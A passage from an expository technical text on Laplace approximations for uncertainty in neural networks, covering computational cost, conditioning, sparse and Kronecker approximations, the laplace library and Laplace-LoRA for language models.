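f(x) = W · max(0, x − k)

and two data points, (0, 0) and (4, 2). The kink k can be anywhere from 0 up to just below 4, provided that W = 2/(4 − k):

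| Kink k | Weight W | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 |

These settings agree at the data and disagree in between, as in-between uncertainty requires. A mean-field distribution treats W and k as independent, so if it lets both vary over these ranges, it will also combine k = 1 with W = 2, which gives an output of 6 at x = 4 instead of 2. It must therefore either fit the data badly or keep both parameters almost fixed, which removes the uncertainty in the gap. According to Foong and colleagues, in practice it switches off some hidden units and fits the data with as few precisely fixed parameters as possible.

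The same effect appears in the predictive formula, where J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ is a sum of terms JᵢJⱼΣᵢⱼ. The terms with i = j are never negative, so only correlations between different parameters can cancel them. In the two-parameter network at x = 1, the diagonal terms add up to 3.61 and the correlation removes 2.72, leaving 0.88. At an input where the Jacobian points in another direction, the correlation may cancel less of the variance or even add to it. Without correlations, the variance at the data can be small only if the parameter variances are shrunk, which narrows the error bars everywhere.

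Foong and colleagues also proved a stricter result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose the input weights are fixed and the output weights Wᵢ are independent. If aᵢ is the number that enters unit i, the output variance is

Σᵢ Var(Wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ)² + Var(b)

where b is the output bias. Each squared term is flat up to a kink and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex in x. A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function cannot be higher between two points than at both of them. The variance in the gap therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances on either side.

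The proof does not cover tanh units or uncertain input weights. To see how far the result extends, Foong and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on the sine data. The variance was convex when only the output weights were uncertain and independent, as the proof requires, and it was still convex when mean-field inference covered all the weights. In the third network, they fixed the input weights but let the output weights be correlated. On this problem, those correlations alone were enough to widen the error bars in the gap.

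The gap remains a common test. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) includes a regression problem with a gap, and its geometric method for sampling parameters captures the extra uncertainty.

### Variance left over at the training points

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, object that linearised Laplace remains uncertain at the training points even when the data contain no noise. They define underfitting as a difference, on the training data, between the average prediction and the trained network's own. Linearised Laplace never underfits in this sense, because its mean output is f(x, θ*) at every input. Their theorem concerns the variance. For a network with one output, the predictive variance at any training point lies between

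γ²/(γ² + α) and λ²/(λ² + α)

where γ and λ are the smallest and largest singular values of the matrix of all N training Jacobians. Since γ is very likely above zero in a large network, the variance is positive. Yet a network that has seen a noise-free target should have no doubt about its value.

These bounds assume a noise variance of 1. For a general noise variance σ², a training example's own contribution to the curvature is alone enough to keep the predictive variance at that example below σ². So in regression with little noise, if σ² is set to match, the predictive variance at the training points is close to zero.

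The objection is stronger for classification, which has no σ² to adjust. The corresponding limit for a two-class network is 1/(p(1 − p)), or about 100 for a training example classified with p = 0.99, even if its label is certainly correct. Miani and colleagues propose allowing only parameter changes that leave the linearised training predictions unchanged.

### When the linear expansion can be trusted

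The formula gives an error bar even when the network is far from linear over the width of the Gaussian. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates*. They fitted a network with 18 parameters to 50 simulated measurements of a galaxy's rotation speed at different radii, and used it to estimate a quantity related to the galaxy's mass. The true value of that quantity was 0.851.

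The linearised network gave a 68% interval of 0.849 to 0.877. A reference spline, a smooth curve whose exact posterior is easy to calculate, gave almost the same interval, 0.847 to 0.877. Rerunning the original network with parameters drawn from the Gaussian gave 0.47 to 8.50.

A few directions that the data barely constrained caused this enormous range. In one of them, the predicted speed at the relevant radius was 0.63, but a step of one standard deviation raised it to 1.42 one way and to 1.36 the other. A linear response would have raised it one way and lowered it the other. Ibata and colleagues turned this into a check for any direction v along which the Gaussian has standard deviation s:

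Q = size of s·Jv / size of ½[f(θ* + sv) + f(θ* − sv) − 2f(θ*)]

The numerator of Q is the linear response to a step of one standard deviation, and the denominator measures the curved part of the response. A value below 1 means that curvature dominates. The check needs only two extra evaluations of the network per direction. Five of the twelve retained directions had Q below 1, and those five had produced the interval up to 8.50. The linearised interval nevertheless matched the spline's, so a low Q is a reason to examine the error bar more closely, but not proof that it is wrong.

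For a more demanding test, they refitted the network to 48 simulated datasets with fresh noise. If the linear expansion were accurate, the spread of the refitted curves would match the predicted error bars. When they started each refit from the trained weights, the spread was 1.13 times as large as predicted. For twelve of the datasets they also refitted from the original initial weights, which gave a factor of 1.30. The error bars were worse for a quantity that depends on the slope of the curve, with factors of 1.36 and 2.27, although the last is very imprecise. Reducing the noise to an eighth, which should make a linear expansion more accurate, did not remove the discrepancy. Part of it probably comes from refits that settle on a different solution, which no expansion around a single set of weights can represent.

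The activation function also affects how far a linear expansion stays accurate. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) considers leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative values where ReLU has zero slope. A network of these units is exactly linear in its input until a change pushes some unit across its kink, and the linear approximation remained accurate for fairly large changes beyond that. But linearised Laplace expands in the parameters, and the output contains products of weights from different layers. The output can therefore curve as the parameters change even when no unit crosses a kink, as it does in the two-parameter network.

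Linearisation also affects how quickly the error bars shrink as data accumulate. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that under linearisation the posterior variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, as in an ordinary linear model with well-determined parameters. With other methods, including ensembles, the uncertainty of image classifiers followed power laws whose exponents varied with the architecture and the training procedure, and in one experiment it grew with more data. The 1/N rate may therefore come more from the linear model than from the network it approximates. It also does not predict how uncertainty behaves in fine-tuning. When Rosso and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to the LoRA parameters of Phi-2, a pretrained language model, the uncertainty stayed flat however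 much fine-tuning data they used. They think this is probably because the model had already seen far more data in pretraining.

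## Why the exact method costs the cube of the parameter count

All the full-matrix results above come from small networks, because the exact method has to build and factorise a P×P matrix. Immer and colleagues put its practical limit at around 10,000 parameters. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, from October 2026, still describes computing and inverting the curvature matrix as intractable for neural networks.

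### The cost of each step

A fully connected network with 13 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 3,301 parameters. This is about the size that Foong and colleagues used on the UCI datasets. The table assumes this network and 500 training examples, and counts each addition or multiplication as one operation.

| Step | General cost | This network |
|---|---|---|
| One training pass through the data | a few times NP operations | about 10⁷ |
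| Computing all Jacobians | a few times NCP operations | about 10⁷ |
| Adding up G | about NCP² operations | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Storing G | P² numbers | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| Factorising G + αI | about P³/3 operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Predictive variance at one new input | about CP² operations | 1.1 × 10⁷ |

Foong and colleagues trained their Laplace networks for at most 400 passes. Here, 400 passes would take about 4 × 10⁹ operations, so fitting the Gaussian takes about four times as much arithmetic as training the network.

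The Jacobians take little computation in this example because there is only one output. A Jacobian needs one backward pass for each output, whereas training needs only one per example because the loss is a single number. Storing the Jacobians can also be a problem. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses an 11-million-parameter image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures in 100 classes. The classifier's Jacobians contain 5.5 × 10¹³ numbers, or 220 terabytes in single precision (four bytes per number). A program can avoid storing them all by adding each example's contribution to G and then discarding its Jacobian.

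Each output of each example contributes P² products to G, but only about half are distinct because G is symmetric. Each distinct product takes one multiplication and one addition, so the whole sum takes about NCP² operations. Immer and colleagues give a higher figure, of order NC²P², but multiplying Λₙ into the Jacobian first removes one factor of C. Summing G takes more operations than factorising it when NC exceeds P/3. For the 11-million-parameter classifier, the sum would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations and the factorisation about 4 × 10²⁰.

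The computation in the last row of the table must be repeated for every prediction. Running the 3,301-parameter network takes about 2P operations, so computing an error bar takes about 1,650 times as many operations as the prediction itself.

### Where the cube comes from

The standard way to solve equations with a matrix A is elimination. One subtracts a multiple of the first row from every other row, choosing the multiples so that the rest of the first column becomes zero. The entry in row i and column j changes to

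aᵢⱼ − aᵢ₁a₁ⱼ / a₁₁

This updates all (P − 1)² entries outside the first row and column. Each update takes a multiplication and a subtraction, but symmetry makes half of the updates unnecessary, so the first round takes about (P − 1)² operations. The second round takes about (P − 2)², and so on down to a single entry. The total is about P³/3 operations, because the shrinking squares stack into a pyramid with a P×P base and height P.

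The argument requires a dense matrix, one with few zeros. G is usually dense because its entry for two parameters is zero only if their derivatives do not overlap on any example or if the products cancel. If all the off-diagonal entries were zero, P divisions would be enough, which is why diagonal approximations need so little computation.

For a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, the usual form of elimination is the Cholesky factorisation. It writes A = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. For the matrix from the two-parameter network,

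G + αI = (1.286, 0.683; 0.683, 0.630)

L = (1.134, 0; 0.602, 0.517)

In 1969 Strassen showed how to multiply and invert dense P × P matrices with an exponent of about 2.81 instead of 3. Standard software still uses the cubic method, and a faster method would still have to store the matrix's P² entries.

### Three uses of the factorisation

To find the predictive variance, one solves Lu = J(x)ᵀ from the top row down and sums the squares of the entries of u. This avoids computing the full inverse, which would take about P³ operations. In the two-parameter network at x = 1, the Jacobian is (1.042, 0.656), so u = (0.919, 0.198) and the variance is 0.88, as before. A network with C outputs requires solving C such systems, each taking about P² operations.

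To draw parameters, sampled Laplace needs L. It draws a vector z of P independent standard normal numbers, solves Lᵀδ = z, and adds δ to θ*. The result has covariance (G + αI)⁻¹. Each draw takes about P² further operations. Linearised predictions avoid these repeated solves by sampling the C outputs directly.

Computing the marginal likelihood requires the log-determinant of G + αI, which equals twice the sum of the logarithms of L's diagonal entries. In the example it is −1.07. This takes only P logarithms once L is known, but changing α changes the matrix, so trying twenty values of α takes twenty cubic-time factorisations. One can avoid this by computing the eigenvalues λᵢ of G once, also in cubic time, and then summing log(λᵢ + α) for each α. This doesn't work if each layer has its own α, because the prior then changes the eigenvectors too.

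MacKay's older procedure for choosing α avoids the determinant but not the cube. As Antorán and colleagues describe it, one repeatedly sets α to γ/‖θ‖², where θ is the linearised model's minimum and

γ = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

The effective dimension γ measures how many directions the data determine. It is 0.88 out of 2 in the two-parameter network. Computing it directly requires inverting the P×P matrix.

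### From kilobytes to exabytes

The next table shows how the cost grows with the size of the network. The two smallest networks are the kind that Foong and colleagues used. The LeNet and the ResNet are image classifiers from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024). The vision transformer, another image model, is the size of the largest one in *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani and colleagues). The memory figures are for the full matrix in single precision, and the times assume a steady 10¹³ operations per second.

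| Network | Parameters | Memory for the matrix | Operations to factorise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50–1 | 151 | 91 kB | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 0.1 microseconds |
| 13–50–50–1 | 3,301 | 44 MB | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 millisecond |
| LeNet | 44,426 | 7.9 GB | 2.9 × 10¹³ | 3 seconds |
| Small ResNet | 272,378 | 297 GB | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 11 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 28 million | 3.1 PB | 7 × 10²¹ | 23 years |
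| Billion-parameter model | 1 billion | 4 EB | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 million years |

A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes, and an exabyte (EB) is a thousand petabytes. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the memory by four and the work by eight.

Although the arithmetic grows faster than the memory needed, memory often runs out first. The small ResNet would need only eleven minutes of arithmetic, but its matrix is almost four times too large for a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Such a processor can hold the full matrix for at most about 141,000 parameters, or 200,000 if the program stores only half of the symmetric matrix. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* uses the full matrix only in its toy experiments and describes it as too large to build for networks that classify CIFAR images.

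The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) also treats memory as the first bottleneck and time as the second, because a program that needs too much memory cannot run at all, while a slow one only takes longer. Miani argues that memory use for modern networks can grow at most linearly with P, which leaves room for a few vectors the size of θ but not for a P × P matrix.

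### Poor conditioning

Even when the matrix fits in memory, rounding errors can spoil the calculation. The condition number of a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. It sets an upper limit on how much small errors can grow when one solves equations with the matrix. In *Bayes without Underfitting*, Miani and colleagues write that the condition number of the Gauss–Newton matrix easily exceeds 10⁶. Measured spectra of this matrix typically have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero.

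The prior helps, because adding α raises every eigenvalue. If the data leave at least one direction unconstrained, the condition number of G + αI is

κ = (λ_max + α)/α

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of G. In the two-parameter network κ is 8.6 at α = 0.2, but 759 at α = 0.002. A weak prior therefore makes the equations harder to solve. More training data usually increase κ too, because G is a sum over examples.

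Single precision carries about seven significant digits, and a condition number of 10⁶ can make six of them unreliable. Double precision carries about sixteen, so about ten would remain, but it doubles every memory figure in the table.

Conditioning matters even more for iterative solvers, which avoid factorising the matrix. To find a predictive variance, they start with a guess for the solution to (G + αI)u = J(x)ᵀ and improve it step by step, using only products of the matrix with vectors. According to Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, multiplying G by a vector takes about twice as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require building G. The total computation then depends on how many steps the solver needs.

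For the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver of this kind, the error after k steps is at most

2 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ

times the initial error, measured in a norm that depends on the matrix. With κ = 100, this bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction after 38 steps. With κ = 10⁶, it takes about 3,800 steps, each of which goes through all the training data.

The bound is pessimistic when only a few eigenvalues are large, because in exact arithmetic the method needs roughly one extra step for each of them. Rounding errors can undo this advantage. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg demonstrated the problem with the Lanczos algorithm, a close relative of conjugate gradients that finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix. The vectors it computes should all be perpendicular to one another. In a 40-step run on a LeNet with about 44,000 parameters, rounding errors tilted them back towards eigenvectors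 already found, and the algorithm returned several copies of the same one. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones fixes this but requires storing every vector. The researchers also noticed that the uncorrected version became less stable as the condition number grew.

Some of the poor conditioning comes from the arbitrary scales of individual parameters. Antorán and colleagues divide each parameter's derivatives by the square root of that parameter's diagonal entry in G, which they say may improve the conditioning. If G were diagonal with entries 10,000 and 1, this would reduce its condition number from 10,000 to 1. Rescaling cannot remove weakly constrained combinations of parameters, such as the one in the two-parameter network.

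### The rank of the data part

Each example constrains at most C directions, so the rank of G (the number of its non-zero eigenvalues) is at most NC. For softmax classification the limit is N(C − 1), because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the 3,301-parameter network with 500 examples, at least 2,801 eigenvalues of G + αI are exactly α. Elimination on the full matrix does not use this fact. If J now stands for all the training Jacobians stacked together, the P×P matrix JᵀJ and the NC×NC matrix JJᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, as Miani's thesis points out. The kernel form uses the smaller matrix, so its cost is cubic in NC instead of P.

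This does not help if NC is also large. Antorán and colleagues include a case with 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, so NC is 1.2 billion, and the network has 25 million parameters. Both matrices are too large to factorise.

The two-parameter network shows the opposite extreme. Only one of its examples has a non-zero Jacobian, so G has rank one, and with σ² = 1 the predictive variance at that example is

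‖J‖² / (‖J‖² + α) = 1.516/1.716 = 0.88

This matches the Cholesky result without factorising anything. With a million parameters and one such example, the same formula would take about two million operations, while the factorisation would take 3 × 10¹⁷. The cubic growth therefore comes from factorising the P×P matrix, and exact error bars can be computed with fewer operations.

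## Cheaper versions that discard correlations

The oldest way to avoid factorising the P×P matrix is to replace it with a simpler one, either by setting most of its entries to zero or by holding most of the parameters fixed. Both methods discard some of the correlations that keep error bars narrow at the data and wide in gaps between data points. The four common versions use the diagonal, Kronecker factors, the last layer or a chosen subnetwork.

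### The diagonal

The diagonal version keeps only the P diagonal entries of G. For a network with one output, the predictive variance becomes

Σᵢ Jᵢ(x)² / (Gᵢᵢ + α)

which is essentially Denker and LeCun's formula from 1991. It needs P numbers of storage and P divisions, and once the Jacobian is known, an error bar takes only a few operations per parameter.

The quantity 1/(Gᵢᵢ + α) is the variance parameter i would have if all the other parameters were known exactly, so it is never larger than the parameter's variance under the full matrix. In the two-parameter network, the diagonal version gives variances of 0.78 and 1.59 instead of 1.84 and 3.75.

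The output's variance can still be too large, because the diagonal version discards the correlations that would cancel part of it. At the training point x = 1 the variance is 1.53, compared with 0.88 for the full matrix. The Gaussian's variance rises from 0.58 to 1.01 along the direction that the data constrain and falls from 5 to 1.36 along the unconstrained direction, which removes most of the contrast between the two.

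### Kronecker factors

A less drastic version keeps correlations within each layer and drops those between layers. Even a single layer's block of G can be too large to store as a dense matrix. A layer that maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers has 262,144 weights, so its block has 6.9 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes up 275 GB in single precision. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces this block with two 512×512 matrices.

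Suppose the layer multiplies its input vector u by a weight matrix W. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the entries of Wu. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies uⱼ and adds the result to entry i, so the derivative of output c with respect to this weight is D_ci uⱼ. One training example therefore contributes

(DᵀΛD)ᵢₖ · uⱼuₗ

to the entry of G for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ. Each entry of the block is a product of one entry from T = DᵀΛD and one entry from S = uuᵀ. The block as a whole is the Kronecker product S ⊗ T, the matrix obtained by replacing every entry Sⱼₗ of S with the block SⱼₗT.

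For a single example this is exact. A sum of Kronecker products is usually not a Kronecker product, though, so the method approximates the sum over examples by

Σₙ Sₙ ⊗ Tₙ ≈ (1/N) (Σₙ Sₙ) ⊗ (Σₙ Tₙ)

The factor 1/N, which Immer and colleagues omit from their printed formula, prevents N identical examples from counting N² times.

Immer and colleagues call this step "quite crude" because it multiplies the input of one example by the derivatives of another. With a single weight, Λ = 1 and two examples, the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the curvature. If the first example has u = 2 and D = 0, and the second has u = 0 and D = 2, neither constrains the weight, so the true curvature is 0, but the approximation gives ½ · 4 · 4 = 8. If the first example has u = 2 and D = 2 and the second has zero for both, the true curvature is 16 and the approximation again gives 8. The approximation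 is exact when Tₙ is the same for every example, as in the last layer of a regression network.

The benefit of the product form is that inverting the two small matrices inverts the large one. Kronecker products multiply according to the rule

(S ⊗ T)(S′ ⊗ T′) = (SS′) ⊗ (TT′)

because the block in row i and column k of the left-hand side is Σⱼ SᵢⱼT · S′ⱼₖT′, which equals (SS′)ᵢₖ TT′. Setting S′ = S⁻¹ and T′ = T⁻¹ turns the right-hand side into the identity matrix, so

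(S ⊗ T)⁻¹ = S⁻¹ ⊗ T⁻¹

For the 512×512 layer, factorising the full block takes 262,144³/3 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, while factorising S and T takes 2 × 512³/3 ≈ 9 × 10⁷. At 10¹³ operations per second, the full block takes about ten minutes and the two factors take about nine microseconds. The two factors together contain 524,288 numbers, or 2.1 MB.

The two weights in the two-parameter network belong to different layers, so the Kronecker version drops their correlation and gives the same error bars as the diagonal version.

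### Adding the prior, and damping

The prior adds αI to each layer's block, and S ⊗ T + αI is generally no longer a Kronecker product. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, who first used Kronecker factors for Laplace's method, kept the product form by adding √α to the diagonal of each factor instead. This is the damping mentioned earlier. It gives

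(S + √αI) ⊗ (T + √αI) = S ⊗ T + √α(S ⊗ I) + √α(I ⊗ T) + αI

The two middle terms do not come from the model. They can only increase the curvature, so they shrink the Gaussian, much more in some directions than in others. If s and t are eigenvalues of S and T, the corresponding variance should be 1/(st + α), but damping changes it to 1/((s + √α)(t + √α)). With α = 1, the two variances compare as follows.

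| s | t | Variance with the exact prior | Variance with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row explains why damping hid the poor fit of sampled Laplace. The data do not constrain this direction, since st = 0, and parameter draws along such directions most easily ruin the original network's predictions. Damping reduces the variance there a hundredfold, so the draws stay close to θ* and the network keeps fitting the data. With damping, only directions in which both eigenvalues are close to zero keep their full prior variance.

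As on CIFAR-10, damping restored most of the lost accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Immer and colleagues measured 84.4% without damping and 91.2% with it, compared with 91.4% for the plain network. Linearised predictions from the undamped Gaussian reached 92.3%.

The size of the shrinkage is also partly arbitrary, because multiplying S by ten and dividing T by ten changes the damped matrix but leaves S ⊗ T unchanged.

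The computation is manageable without damping. Immer and colleagues compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S and T separately. Each eigenvalue of S ⊗ T is the product of an eigenvalue of S and an eigenvalue of T, which lets them add α to each product exactly. An eigendecomposition takes more arithmetic than elimination, but only a few billion operations for two 512×512 matrices.

### The last layer, or a chosen subnetwork

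The other two versions keep a dense matrix but apply it to fewer parameters. Last-layer Laplace fixes every earlier layer at its trained weights, which leaves a linear model on the last hidden layer's features. Because the output is linear in the remaining weights, the linearisation is exact, and linearised and sampled Laplace give the same predictions (Daxberger and colleagues).

With 512 features and 10 classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights, and its matrix takes up 105 MB. With 1,000 classes, it has 512,000 weights and the matrix takes up about a terabyte, so a last layer with many outputs needs a further approximation, such as Kronecker factors.

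Subnetwork Laplace selects weights from anywhere in the network. It comes from *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2021), an earlier paper by Daxberger and others. Ideally one would choose the subset whose Gaussian is closest to the full one, but comparing all subsets is infeasible. The method therefore treats the weights as independent while choosing among them, so the best subset is the weights with the largest variances. Calculating these variances exactly would require inverting the full matrix, so the method estimates them with a diagonal approximation. Once the subset is chosen, the method keeps all the correlations within it.

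This selection rule can choose useless weights. If a ReLU unit is off for every training example, the data do not constrain its incoming weights, so they have the largest possible variance, 1/α, and the rule selects them first. But changing them slightly has no effect on the output unless a new input switches the unit on.

For the same α and σ², neither last-layer nor subnetwork Laplace can give a larger predictive variance than the full matrix. Fixing a parameter is equivalent to conditioning the Gaussian on its value, which never increases the variance of the rest. In the two-parameter network, the last layer alone gives a variance of 0.68 at x = 1, where the full matrix gives 0.88. At x = 2 the figures are 8.5 and 8.8. If the subnetwork keeps a single parameter, its selection rule picks the same weight, so its results are identical.

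The missing variance can matter more in a deep network. If the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a training example, last-layer Laplace gives both the same error bar, because it leaves out uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones.

### Costs side by side

The table compares the costs for a classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs. Without biases it has 668,672 weights.

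| Version | Keeps | Drops | Memory | Operations to factorise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | all correlations | nothing | 1.8 TB | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | too large for most networks |
| Diagonal | each weight's own curvature | all correlations | 2.7 MB | 7 × 10⁵ | too little contrast between data and gaps |
| Kronecker factors | correlations within a layer, in product form | correlations between layers | 6.7 MB | 3.4 × 10⁸ | mixes the inputs of some examples with the derivatives of others |
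| Last layer | all correlations in the last layer | uncertainty about earlier layers | 105 MB | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | treats the features as certain |
| Subnetwork of 10,000 weights | all correlations among the chosen weights | uncertainty about the other weights | 400 MB | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | depends on which weights one chooses |

Kronecker factors for the entire network take up far less memory than a dense matrix for the last layer alone. But they require more programming, because each type of layer needs its own derivation. Miani and colleagues list this as a drawback compared with the diagonal and last-layer versions, which work with any architecture.

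### How much accuracy the approximations lose

Immer and colleagues compared the full matrix with the diagonal on the eight small UCI classification datasets described earlier, using linearised predictions throughout. The table gives the test negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for the five datasets with the most classes or the clearest differences.

| Dataset | Plain network | Full matrix | Diagonal | Diagonal, refitted |
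|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.618 | 0.432 |
| Waveform | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.364 |
| Digits | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.149 |
| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.327 | 0.248 |

The diagonal had a higher average than the full matrix on all eight datasets, although by at most 0.06 on the other three. On the vehicle dataset, the average rose from 0.428 with the full matrix to 0.618 with the diagonal, so the typical probability assigned to the correct class fell by 17%. The full matrix gave no improvement over the plain network on this dataset. Immer and colleagues tuned α separately for each version, so a poorly chosen prior is unlikely to explain the diagonal's worse results.

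In the last column, variational inference refits the Gaussian to the linearised network but still treats all parameters as independent. This recovers most of the loss from the diagonal approximation, so on these datasets much of that loss comes from how Laplace's method sets the centre and the variances, rather than from independence alone. However, the test examples were random samples of the data and did not lie in a gap, where correlations matter most.

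Miani and colleagues tested a toy regression problem with a gap between groups of data. The error bars from sparse versions of Laplace failed to widen in the gap, while posteriors that kept all the correlations gave wider ones. Foong and colleagues found that this failure need not occur for the last layer when the input weights are fixed.

Keeping correlations also helped with a larger network. Miani and colleagues trained an image classifier with 4 million parameters on photographs of celebrities, leaving out three classes of face, and tested whether the predictive variance could identify those classes as unfamiliar. A low-rank approximation, which keeps correlations across the whole network, scored 0.80 for bald faces, 0.74 for faces with glasses and 0.64 for faces with moustaches. The diagonal approximation scored 0.54, 0.57 and 0.45, while guessing would score 0.5.

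Their tests on four standard image datasets show how the diagonal and the last layer differ. On Fashion-MNIST, the diagonal reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5% and raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.325 to 0.922. Last-layer Laplace stayed within 0.02 of the plain network's likelihood on all four datasets. Its predictive variance was better than the plain network's confidence at detecting unfamiliar images in all three tests with networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, but worse in the other seven tests. (Last-layer Laplace has theoretical advantages for ReLU classifiers far from the data, which a later section discusses.)

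The ranking of the versions can depend on the tuning method. On the noisy sine wave of Weber and colleagues, choosing α from a grid by marginal likelihood gave negative log-likelihoods of 0.77 for the diagonal, 0.85 for the full matrix and 1.53 for the last layer. Tuning both α and the noise level by gradient descent for predictive likelihood reversed the order, with 0.45 for the last layer, 0.51 for the full matrix and 2.58 for the diagonal. These results come from a single toy problem, so they cannot settle which version is best.

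### The Laplace Redux library

Until 2021, researchers who wanted to use these versions usually had to write their own code, often hundreds of lines. Daxberger and colleagues then released laplace, a library for the neural network framework PyTorch, together with the *Laplace Redux* paper. They argued that people avoided the method because they wrongly believed it required a lot of computation, was hard to implement and performed worse than the alternatives.

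The library divides the method into four choices: which weights to treat as uncertain, how to simplify the curvature matrix, how to tune α, and how to turn the Gaussian into predictions. One example in the paper fits a diagonal Gaussian to all the weights of a trained classifier, tunes α by cross-validation and predicts with the probit approximation, in about ten lines of code. Another fits Kronecker factors to the last layer and differentiates the marginal likelihood. The library uses two existing packages, BackPACK and ASDL, to calculate the curvature.

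By default, the library starts from a trained network and treats only the last-layer weights as uncertain, so it leaves out all uncertainty about the features, although it also offers Kronecker factors for the whole network. Daxberger and colleagues based the defaults on their own experiments and expected them to work decently in most cases.

Weber and colleagues' laplax, released in 2025, serves a similar purpose for the JAX framework. It includes full, diagonal and low-rank versions, and users can restrict any of them to the last layer or a subnetwork by passing in only those weights. At its release, users had to supply Kronecker factors from another package.

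### Adapters of language models

Language models are far too large for a dense matrix, but fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added weights. In LoRA, the adapter for each pretrained weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied Laplace's method to these thin matrices in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* and called the result Laplace-LoRA. They knew of only one earlier use of Laplace on a language model, in which Daxberger and colleagues treated the last layer on top of a 66-million-parameter model as uncertain.

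Yang and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Its LoRA adapters had about 6 million parameters, for which a dense matrix would still take 144 TB, so they treated A and B as separate layers with Kronecker factors. A typical A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so one factor is 8×8 but the other is 4,096×4,096, as large as the pretrained matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid training. They therefore replaced the large factor with a low-rank approximation, which they built step by step without forming the full factor.

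They fine-tuned the model on six question-answering tasks and measured the test negative log-likelihood after 5,000 training steps:

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Ensemble of three | Laplace, output layer only | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 3.15 | 2.46 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 1.51 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
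| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement comes from better probabilities. Restricting Laplace to the output layer lost much of the gain, and nearly all of it on the last three tasks. A diagonal version over the adapters gave no consistent improvement. Yang and colleagues found that sampling the logits worked considerably better than the closed-form approximations to the averaged softmax, possibly because these ignore correlations between the logits.

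WinoGrande questions have two possible answers, so always giving each a probability of one half would score 0.69. The plain model scored a far worse 3.15 on the small version, even though it answered 67% of the questions correctly. Its score was so poor because it gave many wrong answers a probability close to one. Always giving the model's chosen answer a probability of 0.67 would score about 0.63, so most of the improvement to 0.60 could come from lowering the model's confidence on every question.

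Temperature scaling makes this kind of correction much more simply, by dividing all logits by a single number chosen on validation data. Yang and colleagues compared it with Laplace after setting aside a fifth of the training data for tuning both. Laplace on all adapters had the better likelihood on all six tasks, but only by 0.01 to 0.05, and lower calibration error on five of the six. Unlike temperature scaling, Laplace can also be tuned without validation data, by using the marginal likelihood to choose α, as in the results in the table.

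Fitting the Gaussian added only 1–5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning. But in tests with models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* found that Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory at prediction time than any other method, and that the requirement grew steeply with model size. Laplace-LoRA was also slower than plain fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' overhead figures are consistent with these results because they cover training and calculating the factors, but not predictions.

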